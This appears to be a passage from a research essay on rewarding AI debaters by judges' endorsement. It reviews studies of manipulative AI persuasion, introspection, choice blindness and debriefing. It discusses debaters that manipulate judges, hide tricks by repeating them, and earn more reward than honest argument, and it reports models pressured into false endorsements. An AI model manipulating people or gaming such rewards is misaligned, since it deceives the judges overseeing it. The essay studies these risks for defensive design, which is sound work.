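Ruth can learn from a tag that the debater tried to make her feel guilty, but not whether guilt changed her mind or whether she should object.

Lists of tactics are easy to come by. El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI*, sort the ways in which AI systems persuade people into six mechanisms:

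- building trust and rapport
- seeming human
- personalisation
- deception and lack of transparency
- manipulative strategies, such as threats, stirring up fear and pressure to conform
- altering the way a choice is presented, for instance by cherry-picking facts.

They define manipulative output as output likely to change or reinforce what people believe, want or do by exploiting cognitive biases or misrepresenting information, in ways likely to damage their decision-making. They call that damage a process harm, which can occur even if the person ends up with a sensible belief. They distinguish it from outcome harms, which rational persuasion can cause too. The endorsement question is meant to get Ruth to report process harm.

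But a mechanism on this list isn't necessarily harmful. The list includes politeness, under trust and rapport. El-Sayed and colleagues see little inherent harm in personalisation, and think that fitting a good argument to the listener can be part of rational persuasion. They also admit that the line between rational persuasion and manipulation is "hard to sustain in practice", giving the example of a fitness coach who cites the proven benefits of exercise while shaming a client about his body. Ruth could truthfully be told that the debater was polite, adapted to her views and emphasised what they had in common. This would sound sinister, even though most good teachers do the same things.

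Even tactics that nearly everybody dislikes may not be what changes people's minds. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar et al., 2026) reports nine studies of 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India, on public policy, investments and health supplements. Some participants read cards that favoured one option. The others talked to Gemini 3 Pro, which always had a hidden goal. The researchers told it to use manipulative tactics in one version and not to deceive anyone or invent facts in the other.

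A language model then searched the policy conversations for eight tactics. It found at least one in 30.3% of replies when Gemini had instructions to manipulate, and in 8.8% when it didn't. Yet on policy questions the two versions changed people's beliefs about equally often, and both did so more often than the cards. The manipulative version did better on some measures in the investment and health studies, but the frequency of the tactics did not consistently predict how many people changed their minds.

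Individual tactics had odder results. People were less likely to move toward Gemini's position in conversations where it appealed to fear or guilt, and more likely to where it disparaged others or made participants doubt their surroundings. *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing* (Moore, Goodman and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result for appeals to authority. In both 32 conversations with an AI persuader and 750 debates from an earlier study, people moved less when the persuader relied more on authority, and emotional appeals had no clear association with belief change.

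These are all correlations, and the causation may be reversed, since a model might resort to guilt when someone is already refusing to change their mind. Still, they show how an accurate disclosure could mislead Ruth. She reads that the debater used a guilt trip, assumes it worked, and disowns a change of mind that came entirely from the argument about pigs.

### Replaying the debate without one passage

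A more direct check, which the passage-weighted reward might require, is to randomly assign similar judges to see either the full debate or a version with one passage removed. If the judges average 0.70 after the full debate and 0.52 after the version without the guilt trip, the guilt trip accounts for 0.18. This check doesn't rely on the debater's account of what it did or on Ruth's sense of what moved her.

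This is expensive because people differ so much in how far their beliefs move. In DISARM, the standard deviation of the belief shifts was about 24 points. With that much variation, an 80% chance of detecting a 12-point effect at the 5% significance level requires about 63 judges per version, and the same chance of detecting a 3-point effect requires about 1,000. A debate with ten passages needs eleven versions, so looking for 3-point effects in all of them would take about 11,000 judges. At about $7 per participant, which is what Smith and colleagues paid, one debate would cost about $77,000. Taking judges' starting credences into account would reduce the number of judges needed, but nobody could afford this for every debate in a training run. Researchers could use it to spot-check disclosures from a cheaper source.

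The result is also an average, which may not apply to Ruth. Moore and colleagues asked people for their belief after every message from the persuader, instead of only before and after the conversation. The records fell into two clusters, one of 44 people whose beliefs barely moved and one of 40 people whose beliefs moved a long way early on and then drifted partly back. An average over two such groups describes hardly anyone in either. A passage that moved judges like Ruth by 18 points on average may have moved her by 40 points or not at all.

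If the opponent spent its next turn answering the guilt trip, that reply makes no sense once researchers remove the guilt trip. If they remove the reply too, they measure the effect of the whole exchange, not just the guilt trip. They can instead have the debaters continue from the cut, but then the judges read a different debate.

Passages can also interact. Suppose that judges who read neither of two passages stay at 0.40. Those who read only the argument about pigs reach 0.52, those who read only the guilt trip reach 0.45, and those who read both reach 0.70, because shame makes them more receptive to the argument. Removing the guilt trip lowers the result by 0.18 and removing the argument lowers it by 0.25. These drops add up to 0.43, although the debate moved judges by only 0.30. Removing one passage at a time can also understate a passage's effect, which is more dangerous. If the debater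 mentions its invented consensus twice, and either mention would have been enough, then removing one of them changes nothing and neither is flagged, so a debater could learn to avoid detection by repeating every trick.

The Shapley value, a standard way in game theory to divide up a joint effect, averages what each passage contributes over every order in which the passages could be added. Here it assigns 0.185 to the argument and 0.115 to the guilt trip, which add up to 0.30, as the passage-weighted reward requires. But it splits equally the part of the effect that occurs only when both passages are present. That is only a convention, and one could argue that all of that part should be assigned to the guilt trip. The method also needs a version of the debate for every combination of passages, or 1,024 versions for ten passages.

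Removing all the suspect passages at once would need far fewer judges, only two groups. Duplicates won't mask the effect as long as the disclosure has identified them all. If judges who never saw any of those passages still reach 0.68, the tactics hardly mattered, and Ruth should know that before she disowns anything.

Replays would take almost no effort with simulated judges, but ordinary language models are poor substitutes for people. Moore and colleagues had a model score how human each participant's behaviour seemed, out of 100. Real people scored 80.0, a language model playing a person scored 64.7, and the researchers' own simulator scored 81.3. Their simulator splits each message into separate claims, uses them to adjust the probabilities in a small network of related beliefs, and then has a language model write the reply. The choice of simulator also affected the results, with the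 ordinary model moving towards a naive persuader's position and the belief network moving slightly away from it.

The belief network looks promising, though the evaluator that found it lifelike was another language model. A drawback here is that its designers decided in advance how strongly each simulated person responds to logic, authority or emotion. If researchers removed a guilt trip from the input to see its effect, they would partly be measuring the designers' decision.

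### A disclosure is also an attempt to persuade

Even a well-researched disclosure is meant to change what Ruth thinks about her own change of mind. Like the debater, its author has to choose what to include, what to stress and what to put last.

In *How much can value learning be disentangled*, the AI alignment researcher Stuart Armstrong doubts that anyone can define explanation in a way that excludes manipulation. Even a perfectly well-meaning AI that wants to tell you something important will simplify, leave out details and emphasise whatever helps you understand, and a clever manipulator would do the same. Requiring the AI to be truthful doesn't help, for the same reason it didn't in the octopus debate. The only difference Armstrong can find is whether you understand the situation better at the end. But rewarding an AI for that means rewarding it for producing a particular state of mind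 in us, which he thinks amounts to rewarding manipulation.

One commenter objected that by this standard a teacher manipulates her students, and that teachers seem to measure understanding well enough. Armstrong replied that some religious groups do regard secular schooling as indoctrination, and that we use our own values when we decide they are wrong. His reply suggests only that no definition of manipulation will be neutral between different people's values, which is narrower than his original claim. It doesn't show that explaining and manipulating are the same thing. The search for a definition that an AI system couldn't exploit continues in a more recent post, *Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)*.

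Another comment gives an example that is more worrying for disclosure. You believe that one slot machine pays 1 on average and another pays 2, when they really pay 1/2 and 2/3. Somebody shows you a long run of results from the second machine. You correctly learn that it pays 2/3, so you switch to the first machine, which is worse. Everything you saw was true and you understand the machines better than before, but you have been led to the wrong choice.

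Something similar could easily happen to Ruth if each debater used one trick and the two tricks moved her equally far in opposite directions. A disclosure that accurately exposed only one trick would teach her something about the debate but move her further from the view the honest arguments alone would have given her. The disclosure therefore has to cover both debaters, even when researchers only want to score one.

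Armstrong suggests banning the most manipulative practices, which can help even without a precise boundary. For disclosures, this could mean a fixed form with the same questions about each side, a word limit, and an author whose reward doesn't depend on Ruth's answers. Researchers could also measure how persuasive the disclosure itself is by giving some judges a disclosure describing a guilt trip that never took place and counting how many disown their change of mind anyway. If many do, Ruth's answers depend more on the disclosure than on what happened in the debate.

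### Influence that nobody can explain

Asking Ruth to judge how she was persuaded assumes that somebody can explain a bad influence to the person it affected. Armstrong considered an extreme version of this assumption in *Can there be an indescribable hellworld?* (2019). A hellworld is a world that is terrible by our own values, though it may look attractive. He thinks one could be terrible in a way that nobody could describe to us, because there is a limit to what anyone can describe to us, and a much lower limit to what they can describe without changing our values. When a commenter questioned this, he asked whether they could sit through a ten-year lecture without their values changing.

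A summary is easier to provide. Our values come from us, so a trustworthy AI should at least be able to tell us which of our values a world violates and how it inferred that we hold it. If it couldn't, it is hard to see how the values were ours.

This gives disclosure some support. If a debate wronged Ruth by her own standards, somebody should be able to tell her roughly which standard it broke and where. But a rough account may not be enough for her to judge by. One of Armstrong's commenters says he knows that some works of art are bad but can't explain why, and a debate's unfairness might be just as hard to explain. Explaining how a thousand small choices of wording tilted her view might also take so long that her standards would shift while she read. Armstrong's argument also assumes that the AI giving the summary is trustworthy. He is very sceptical that we can build such an AI, and thinks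 that if we could, we would probably already have solved the problem of making AI safe.

*Debate Minus Factored Cognition* (2020) tries to avoid relying on a trustworthy AI. An AI trained only to object to proposals could learn to argue convincingly against almost anything, and there is no ground truth for telling real objections from fake ones. The post therefore also assumes that every bad objection has an explanation of why it is bad, and that if this explanation is bad, there is an explanation of that too.

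For disclosure, this would mean that the opponent could claim the argument about pigs was a trick, and the persuading debater could explain why it wasn't. In the post's scoring system, a debater gains 1 point for an objection that convinces the judge and loses 2 if the other side then refutes it. An accusation is therefore worth making only when it is more than twice as likely to convince Ruth as to be refuted. This would discourage the opponent from calling everything a trick, and the risk of its doing so was the main reason not to let it write the disclosure.

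The scheme breaks down if a debater can always find a false reply that convinces the judge. In a later edit, the post's author conceded that a judge would then be unable to tell honest debaters from dishonest ones, and preferred to assume only that false replies are harder to find during training. Even this assumption is doubtful for accusations of manipulation. If an opponent tells Ruth that she agreed only because she felt ashamed, she can't look that up, and to test it she would have to know what made her agree.

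## Whether judges know what moved them

Skipping the disclosure and asking Ruth what changed her mind would be much easier. She sat through the whole debate, so perhaps she can say whether it was the argument about pigs or the shame. Psychologists have been studying how well people answer such questions since the 1970s, and judges of AI debates answered similar ones in a recent experiment.

### Biased debates about detective stories

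For *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, researchers at Brown University generated 68 debates about four detective stories with known solutions, such as the case of a missing diamond necklace. In each debate, one model accused the real culprit and another accused an innocent suspect. Both set out the facts, made their accusation and answered the other side, and neither was allowed to invent evidence. The researchers left four debates plain. In the other 64, they rewrote one side's accusation and rebuttal to use one of four devices:

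- anchoring, which meant treating a fact from the opening as the standard for judging everything that came later
- verbosity, which meant giving more reasons and detail than the argument needed
- jargon, which meant using legal or forensic terms that added no information
- fallacies, such as attacking a distorted version of the opponent's claim.

The researchers gave the device to the side accusing the culprit in half of the rewritten debates and to the other side in the other half, so that they could separate the effect of the device from the effect of being right.

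The 369 judges each read one debate and earned a small bonus for picking the right side. The devices shifted their verdicts by 8.6 percentage points towards the side using them (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2). Estimates for single devices ran from 7.1 to 11.1 points, but none was individually statistically significant. The study used only rewritten debates that had swayed at least one of six AI judges towards the side using the device and none away from it, so ordinary rhetoric of this kind may have less effect. Verbosity had the largest estimate, but the verbose versions contained an extra relevant reason with supporting facts, so some judges may have been right to find them more convincing.

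After the verdict, the researchers asked the judges whether they had noticed any biased debating. Of those who read a rewritten debate, 55% said they had, compared with 49% of those who read a plain one, a difference that could be due to chance. Only 30% of those who read a rewritten debate could name the side using a device, and only 11% could also pick out the device from a list of descriptions.

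Judges who named the right side had voted for it 48% of the time, compared with 63% for the other judges. Perhaps they recognized the device and discounted what that side said. But they answered the question after voting, and someone who has just voted against a debater may be more willing to call that debater biased. They were also no better at finding the culprit, since 52% of them were right, compared with 51% of the others.

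Judging by these figures, an endorsement reward might work badly without a disclosure. If judges disowned their change of mind whenever they noticed bias, they would endorse about 51% of the changes in plain debates and 45% of those in rewritten ones. By the break-even condition, manipulation would then earn more reward than honest argument once it moved judges about 15% further. This is only a rough illustration, because noticing bias somewhere in a debate isn't the same as disowning its effect.

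### What the judges said had persuaded them

On the questionnaire, judges also rated how far biased reasoning had affected their own decisions, but the paper doesn't report the ratings. It does analyse the explanations that 242 judges wrote with their verdicts, before being asked about bias. Of the 194 explanations that the researchers coded from rewritten debates, 162 mentioned neither a bias nor a flaw in anybody's reasoning. Judges wrote mostly about who had the opportunity to commit the crime, physical evidence, or who had behaved suspiciously. Whichever of these they relied on, they sided with the debater using the device between 62% and 69% of the time.

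Thirteen explanations alluded to a bias, and their writers followed the device about as often as everyone else. The 19 judges who pointed to a flaw in the reasoning followed it less often (47%), though the difference is only a few people. Judges who said they already knew the device were no better at resisting it, and the more confident ones were slightly more likely to follow it.

One judge preferred the verbose side because it mentioned the colonel's baggy suit, whose large pockets could have hidden the necklace. If the pockets were among the added details, this judge described the influence quite accurately but didn't think of it as a rhetorical device.

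Most of the others may not have been mistaken about themselves either. If the devices turned no judge against the side that used them, a shift of 8.6 points means that they decided the verdict for about one judge in twelve. The rest would have voted the same way without the devices, so they were right to leave them out of their explanations. The researchers detected the effect only by comparing groups, and they can't tell which judges' verdicts it changed.

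Speaking order may have mattered more than any device. Judges were right 63% of the time when the debater accusing the culprit spoke first and 41% when that debater spoke second. There were only four stories, each with a fixed order, so the gap could partly reflect how hard each story was. Hardly any judges seem to have mentioned speaking order, since none of the eight categories the researchers used to sort their reasons concerns it.

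### Explaining one's own behaviour

Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, asked 52 passersby to choose the best of four pairs of nylon stockings laid out in a row. The pairs were identical, yet people chose the one on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. Nobody mentioned position when asked to explain their choice, and nearly everybody denied that it had made a difference when asked about it directly.

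Another of their experiments is closer to Ruth's situation. They gave 152 students an extract from John Updike's novel *Rabbit, Run* in which a drunken mother accidentally drowns her baby. Some students read the whole extract, and others read a version missing a description of the baby's messy crib, a description of the baby, or both. The cuts made almost no difference to how moving the students found the extract. But 86% of those who had read about the crib said it had increased the emotional impact. Students who hadn't read the two descriptions predicted much the same effect when the researchers showed them the missing passages.

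This is the same method as replaying a debate without one passage, and it suggests that Ruth could misjudge what changed her mind. She might overlook the influence of the speaking order, or blame a distressing image that didn't affect her.

Nisbett and Wilson think people explain their reactions by asking themselves what would plausibly cause them. In a study by Nisbett and Bellows that they describe, women read the file of an applicant for a counselling job and judged how intelligent, likeable, sympathetic and flexible she was. The researchers varied five things, including whether the applicant was attractive, whether she had spilled coffee at her interview and whether the reader expected to meet her. They compared the actual effect of each on the judgements with the effect the readers reported. The two matched almost perfectly for intelligence, with a correlation of 0.94, but the correlation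 was −0.31 for likeability, 0.14 for sympathy and 0.11 for flexibility.

Other women, who never saw the file, guessed how such facts would affect them. Their guesses closely resembled the readers' reports on all four judgements and were about as accurate. If Ruth is in the same position, she will be right about what moved her when the true cause is one that people would expect, and a stranger could identify it just as well. But critics have disputed the study's statistics, and a later reanalysis found evidence that the readers had some access to their own reasoning.

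People may not know that they have changed their minds. Nisbett and Wilson also describe an experiment by Goethals and Reckman on high school students' views about busing children to integrate schools. A week or two after recording those views, the researchers had the students discuss busing in small groups, each of which included a well-prepared student assigned to argue against the others. Most of the students who had supported busing came to oppose it. When asked to recall their original opinions, and warned that the researchers would check, they on average remembered having opposed it all along. None of the students said that the discussion had changed their position.

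### When people do know

Nisbett and Wilson acknowledged limits in their own studies. They chose situations in which they expected people to be wrong, although they were no better than their subjects at predicting what would have an effect. Some shoppers may have denied the effect of position to avoid looking silly. A person who names another cause may also be naming a real one, since a choice can have several causes. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) argues that sceptics have misread the stockings study because they mistake what introspection is supposed to report on. One way to develop this objection is to say that a shopper may know she chose the pair that looked sheerest to her without knowing why it looked that way.

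The best evidence that people do have insight comes from Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025), in *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*. Participants made 100 choices between two rental homes, or between two films, that differed in nine attributes, such as size and kitchen quality for the homes. They then reported how much weight they had given each attribute, and the researchers worked out the actual weights from the choices. For the average participant, the reported and actual weights correlated at 0.80 and 0.86 in two studies of homes, and at 0.57 for films. Other people who had seen all of a participant's choices judged the weights less accurately than the participant did, so the reports seem to have been more than good guesses.

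Morris and colleagues found that only about 40% of their participants weighed every attribute, while the rest took shortcuts such as relying on a single attribute. Earlier researchers had assumed that everybody weighs every attribute, and under that assumption someone who correctly reports a shortcut will look mistaken.

This is consistent with the stockings study, because Morris and colleagues' participants were reporting on considerations that the researchers had listed and that obviously matter when choosing a home. Nobody asked them whether they preferred whichever home appeared on the right. So Ruth may be able to say that octopus pain counted for more with her than fishermen's livelihoods. She is much less likely to be able to say whether it would have counted for less if the debater had raised it earlier. She also judges the debate once, while Morris and colleagues' participants made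 a hundred choices and could learn from them how they were choosing.

*Invisible Gorillas in the Mind* points out that accurate reports can come from inference and don't necessarily show conscious access to the process. An accurate answer is useful for a reward wherever Ruth gets it from, so the distinction matters only if the debater can find influences that nobody would think to infer.

### Defending an answer one never gave

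Other experiments test for choice blindness, which is when people don't notice that someone has replaced their answer. In the original version, people chose the more attractive of two photographed faces, and the experimenter then used a card trick to hand them the other one and asked why they had chosen it. *Self-Relevance Does Not Moderate Choice Blindness in Adolescents and Children* reports that people missed 87% of these swaps at the time, and that 70% were still undetected after the experiment.

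In *Lifting the Veil of Morality*, Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012) secretly altered people's answers to a survey of moral opinions. They asked 160 people in a park to rate their agreement with 12 statements from 1 to 9. Some people rated general principles, and others rated positions on issues then in the Swedish news, such as government monitoring of email to fight terrorism. A hidden strip of paper then came off the questionnaire, leaving reversed versions of some statements beside the original ratings. Someone who had strongly agreed that the state should be forbidden to monitor email now seemed to have agreed that it should be permitted. The experimenter asked each person to read out and explain three answers, including two for which the statement had been reversed.

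People caught only about four in ten of the reversals immediately, and when they did, they usually assumed they had misread the question. 69% of them accepted at least one reversed answer. Three raters who didn't know the original answers judged that 53% argued unmistakably for the opposite of their own view at least once. Nearly a third of the reversals went unnoticed even when the rating was at either end of the scale. People who said they held strong moral opinions were no better at catching reversals, although politically active people did better on issues in the news than on general principles.

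Hall and colleagues told participants that there was no hurry and that nobody would judge their opinions, and gave them several chances afterwards to mention anything odd. This makes it less likely that participants noticed the reversals but were too polite to say so. The researchers also argue against concluding that people who miss a reversal had no real opinion, since that would imply that half of the Swedish public has no views on the country's best-known moral controversies. They suggest that some of what they found is open-mindedness about hard questions.

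Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, repeated the trick with a task that people do to help train language models. Fifty participants compared pairs of AI answers and chose the better one. Four times per participant, the page that asked for their reasons presented the answer they had rejected as the one they had chosen. They missed 91% of the swaps. That figure is probably higher than it would be for Ruth's view of octopuses, because the texts were unfamiliar, the participants had little reason to care about them, and they couldn't see the two answers side by side when giving their reasons.

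Some of the reasons people gave fitted the answer they had actually chosen. Nine participants who had not objected to any swap when it happened described the swapping in a questionnaire at the end. So a person who says nothing may still have noticed. Wu argues that this makes no difference to training, because the system records only what people report, and an endorsement also records only what people report.

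AI judges have different weaknesses. Wu calmly told fifteen models that they had preferred the answer they had just rejected. Nine accepted this false claim at most 1.5% of the time, but they could still see their original reasons in the conversation. When the first reply had contained only a choice, four models did significantly worse, and one of them, DeepSeek-R1, went from accepting 1.5% of the false claims to 51.7%. Open pressure worked on almost all the models. When Wu described their choice correctly but pushed them to change it, the median model gave in 91% of the time, which would make its endorsements unreliable.

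### Seeing bias in other people

The psychologist Emily Pronin and her colleagues coined the term "bias blind spot" for people's tendency to think themselves less prone to bias than others. Pronin argues that people judge others by their actions but judge themselves by looking inward, and when they find no trace of bias, they conclude that there was none.

Nisbett and Wilson met much the same response in the 1970s. In an experiment by Nisbett and Schachter, people took a series of increasingly strong electric shocks. Some first swallowed a dummy pill after being told it would cause palpitations, trembling and butterflies in the stomach. The researchers expected these people to blame the pill for their fear and so tolerate stronger shocks. They did accept shocks four times as strong as those who took no pill, but only 3 of the 12 reported any thought of blaming the pill. When the experimenter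 explained the theory, they typically found it interesting and agreed that many people would react that way, but said that they hadn't. The psychologist Elliot Aronson told Nisbett and Wilson that his subjects used to say the same.

The researchers' theory about the pill may be wrong, in which case these people were right to reject it. But something about the pill and the instructions had changed their behaviour, and they didn't recognise its effect even with help. Ruth could likewise read and believe that guilt trips move most judges and still be sure that she agreed with the debater for other reasons.

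### Advice from AI

There is less evidence about whether people notice AI systems influencing their opinions. *Reactive Writers* (2026), a study of people writing with AI help, cites earlier experiments in which writing assistants that favoured one side of a social issue consistently changed their users' minds. That result alone doesn't show that the users were unaware of the influence.

*ChatGPT's inconsistent moral advice influences users' judgment* reports an experiment in which Americans read advice from ChatGPT for or against sacrificing one person to save five, then judged whether doing so is right. The advice influenced their answers. *Does a Smarter ChatGPT Become More Utilitarian?* (2025) summarises the finding as a sign that ChatGPT may affect people's moral thinking without their being aware of it. The experiment recruited 1,851 people, but the analysis included only the 767 who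 could later say both what the advice was and who had given it. These people knew about the advice, so if they were unaware of anything, it was the effect the advice had on them. Dropping more than half of the sample weakens the result, since people who remember advice may differ from those who forget it.

*Inconsistent advice by ChatGPT influences decision making in various areas* (Ikeda, 2024) reports two follow-up studies with 1,925 people in total. ChatGPT's advice affected their decisions about as much as an expert's, though not on every question. How easily people were influenced was unrelated to how much they trusted AI, so Ruth couldn't safely treat her distrust of chatbots as evidence that a debater had failed to move her.

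*A moral Turing test* (2026), a more recent experiment on moral justifications, found a similar mismatch. Participants tended to prefer the justifications that AI had written, largely without realising it. Yet they agreed more with those they believed a person had written, whoever the real author was. They seem to have assumed they would prefer a person's moral reasoning, but their actual preferences didn't match that assumption.

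### Which of these failures a disclosure could repair

Some of the judges' mistakes come from a lack of information, which a good disclosure can provide. Its author can point out the device that seven in ten of the Brown judges couldn't place, much as DISARM's tags did. Researchers can show Ruth the 0.40 she recorded before the debate, so she doesn't have to rely on memory as the students in the busing experiment did. If they also show her the exact wording of the question each time, nobody can quietly reverse her answer. They can also tell her if the distressing image had no effect in replays with other judges.

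It is harder to help Ruth apply this information to herself, because replays show only what moves other judges. She still has to decide whether a guilt trip moved her, and the bias blind spot inclines her to think it didn't. If she relies on what seems plausible, she will also tend to accept a disclosure that the argument about pigs moved her and to doubt one that speaking order did, even when the second is correct. Someone writing a disclosure could therefore win her approval just by naming a respectable cause, even a false one.

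A judge's new credence may also survive disclosure because of reasons she thought of herself. People in the choice blindness experiments invented good arguments for views they had never held, and Wu cites studies in which swapping people's responses affected which faces they later chose and how they intended to vote. After the debate, Ruth may likewise think up reasons for her new credence of 0.70. If she keeps it after the disclosure, this could be because the debater's argument was sound or because she has since persuaded herself. Her own reasons may be good, but the debater would be rewarded for them. Researchers could at least avoid asking her to justify her view before she states her final credence.

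The endorsement question should therefore rely as little as possible on Ruth knowing what moved her. She can say whether shaming people is an acceptable way to argue about octopuses without knowing how much it affected her. Researchers could ask her only about the method and measure its effect through replays with other judges. This favours the passage-weighted reward over the gated one, which needs her to judge both the method and its effect in a single answer. Her view of the method could still depend on what she believes moved her, since a judge who is sure that a guilt trip didn't work on her may be quicker to forgive it.

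## What people say once they are told

Even if the disclosure is accurate and Ruth believes all of it, the reward works only if judges like her then withdraw their approval where they were manipulated and keep it where the argument was fair. Nobody seems to have tested both conditions with AI debaters, but for fifty years psychologists have been telling people that an experiment misled them and then asking what they believe.

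### Beliefs that outlast their evidence

*Perseverance in self-perception and social perception* (Ross, Lepper and Hubbard, 1975) reports two experiments with 60 female high school students and 144 female undergraduates. The students tried to tell real suicide notes from fake ones. The researchers told them that they had done well or badly, then admitted that they had assigned these results at random. The students understood and accepted this, but the false results still influenced how they rated their own ability. People who had only watched someone else do the task also kept a false impression of her.

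In the second experiment, some students also heard an explanation of how first impressions can outlast the evidence for them. Ross and colleagues found that this "process" debriefing was generally enough to remove the students' false beliefs about themselves. So a disclosure should probably tell Ruth about this tendency as well as about the debater's tricks. But the feedback had given the students no good reason to believe anything, so the debriefing couldn't remove a justified belief. In a debate, the same warning might make Ruth give up a view that the debater had supported with good reasons.

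Greenspan and Loftus (2022) note that few researchers have checked whether debriefing fully undoes a deception, even though debriefing is central to the ethics of deceptive experiments. Feelings may be especially hard to undo. For her dissertation, Miketta had people play a virtual ball-tossing game in which the other supposed players left some of them out. Those left out felt worse, and the supposedly most effective kind of debriefing didn't help. Some effects lasted for hours. If shame is equally persistent, Ruth may still feel it when she restates her credence, even though she has just read that the debater shamed her on purpose.

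*Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026) reports a more encouraging result. A language model argued for a conspiracy theory with some participants and against one with others. The researchers then told the first group that the model had misled them, and another copy of the model rebutted its false claims one by one. The group's belief in the theory fell by 19.2 points, to below its level before the conversation.

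Under the survival reward, a debater would have lost points for this deception. However, participants received the disclosure and the rebuttal together, so the experiment can't show what effect the disclosure alone would have had. A guilt trip may also contain no false claim to rebut. And the researchers measured belief after a debriefing only in the group the model had misled, so we don't know whether learning about the model's instructions would also have made people it had talked out of a conspiracy theory doubt their new view.

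### Defaults that people know about

A default is the option that takes effect unless a person chooses another. It is a useful test of disclosure because it can change what people choose without giving them any argument.

In *Warning*, Loewenstein, Bryce and colleagues asked people to complete a hypothetical form about the medical care they would want near death. Some forms had answers favouring comfort already ticked, and others had answers favouring prolonging life. Among people who weren't told about these defaults beforehand, an average of 46.9% across five treatments chose comfort over prolonging life when comfort was the default, compared with 30.2% when prolonging life was the default. The researchers then told them about the defaults, including that other participants had received the opposite ones, and asked them to complete a form with nothing ticked. The gap between the two groups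 fell only from 17 percentage points to 11.

This comes close to measuring survival, and about two-thirds of the default's effect survived. People couldn't reasonably treat the ticked answer as a recommendation once they knew that others had received the opposite one. The disclosure may have had even less effect than these figures suggest, because some people might have changed their answers anyway, and no group completed the second form without hearing about the defaults. Loewenstein and colleagues aren't sure why the effect lasted. One possibility they raise is that the ticked answers led people to think about the choice in a way that made those answers seem reasonable.

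The default had no effect on how people answered a broader question about whether comfort or a longer life mattered more. More than three-quarters chose comfort. Perhaps the default only influenced people on questions where they had no firm view, and Ruth is in roughly that position on octopuses.

These results make survival weak evidence that an influence was fair. Suppose that half of all belief changes come from manipulation, and that 90% of honest changes survive disclosure but only 66% of manipulative ones do, as with the default's effect. If Ruth's change survives, the probability that it was honest rises only from 50% to 58%. The survival reward would also favour manipulation in the earlier example, where manipulation moves judges by 15 points and honest argument by 8. Manipulation would earn 9.9 points, and honest argument would earn at most 8.

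In *Ethically Deployed Defaults*, Steffel, Williams and Pogacar disclosed defaults before people chose. In one of their seven experiments, they gave out free hot chocolate at a university, with a sign saying that it came with whipped cream, or without it, unless people asked otherwise. For some people, a second sign explained the default and its purpose. Of these, 90% took the cream when it was the default and 2% when it wasn't. Without the second sign, the figures were 100% and 6%. Steffel and colleagues think that a default makes people focus on reasons to keep it, and that people who know about its influence still don't know how to counter it.

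Across the experiments, disclosure did change how fair people thought the defaults were. This supports asking Ruth separately whether she approves of the method, since disclosure may change her opinion of it without changing her mind about octopuses. But Steffel and colleagues cite earlier research in which people thought better of covert marketing tactics after an explicit disclosure, so a debater might win her approval for a trick by disclosing it.

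Asking people to explain why they preferred one option or the other made them consider both, and this did weaken the defaults. Researchers could likewise ask Ruth to consider the reasons for and against octopus farming before she restates her credence. Asking her to justify 0.70 instead might lead her to invent a defence of it, as people did in the choice blindness experiments.

People's ratings give little sign that they resent defaults. Michaelsen, in *Experiences and Perceptions of Default Nudges*, reports that disclosing a default did not change how readily people followed it. In one experiment, 1,187 people could each donate a 20-cent bonus to hurricane relief. When the default was to donate, 44% donated, compared with 26% when the default was to keep the money. Both groups rated their autonomy at about 7.9 out of 9 and their objection to how the choice was presented at about 2.6. People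 with the donation default saw a slightly greater threat to their freedom of choice.

About half of the participants had read a notice beforehand explaining the default and its likely effect, but 47% of them incorrectly answered a question about the notice. Among those who answered correctly, 43% donated under one default and 35% under the other, a difference that could be due to chance. So some influences may still work after they are disclosed because people don't take in the disclosure, and researchers should check that Ruth has understood hers.

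The high ratings don't prove that people failed to notice manipulation, since a default that anyone can change with a click may be acceptable, and people who understood the notice still felt in control. But if people feel in control whatever happens to them, their ratings can't reveal manipulation. To test whether judges can tell manipulation from acceptable influence, researchers would have to compare a default with an influence that more people consider manipulative.

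### Liking where the method led

People who donated also reported more autonomy and objected less than people who kept the money, whichever default they had. Feeling free may have made them generous, or they may have approved of the procedure because they liked the result. If Ruth approves of a debater's methods because she likes its conclusion, the debater can gain that approval by making the conclusion appealing to her.

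Tannenbaum, Fox and Rogers (2017), in *On the misplaced politics of behavioural policy interventions*, separated the method from the goal. They described five nudges to 462 American adults. Nudges steer people without restricting their choices or changing their financial incentives much. One encouraged people to join a programme by telling them what others in their situation do. Some participants read an example in which this helped high earners claim tax breaks, and others read one in which it helped people on low incomes claim food assistance. Participants then rated the method on several scales, including how ethical, coercive and manipulative it was.

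Both liberals and conservatives rated the same methods more favourably when the goals in the examples matched their politics. The expected difference was 0.62 standard deviations for people who called themselves very liberal and 0.26 for those who called themselves very conservative. In a second study, changing only whether the Bush or the Obama administration had enforced a pension law also changed people's ratings of automatic enrolment. Tannenbaum and colleagues found the same bias among 107 senior state and local officials, despite their experience in government. A survey of 48 mayors found a similar pattern, though that result could be due to chance.

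Survey respondents had explicit instructions to put the example aside and judge the method as a general approach. Asking Ruth whether she would accept a method from a debater arguing the other side is similar, so it may not be enough to make her judge the method in general.

The bias disappeared when Tannenbaum and colleagues described the methods without an example or a sponsor. Researchers could likewise ask a separate panel, without mentioning octopuses, whether it is fair to hold back distressing material until nobody can reply. This would work less well for the vivid description, because the panel would need to know the topic to judge whether the emotion suited it. Tannenbaum and colleagues also suggest giving examples from both sides. Ruth could read about two debaters who shamed a judge, one defending octopus farms and the other attacking them, before saying what she thinks of shaming.

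The correlation between people's opinion of a goal and their opinion of the method was only about 0.3, so most of the variation in their ratings had other causes. But even a modest bias could change which strategy scores higher, because the same increase in endorsement adds more points for a debater that moves judges further. Suppose judges endorse 80% of honest changes and 40% of manipulative ones, and the average changes are 8 and 15 points, as before. Honest argument then scores 6.4 points and manipulation scores 6.0. If judges' liking for their new view raises both endorsement rates by 10 percentage points, honest argument scores 7.2 and manipulation scores 7.5.

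### A secret experiment on Reddit

On the Reddit forum r/ChangeMyView, people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. Users whose views change give a symbol called a delta to the reply that persuaded them, and must explain what changed. Thousands of these explanations are public, but they are of limited use as endorsements because users normally write them without being told how their minds were changed.

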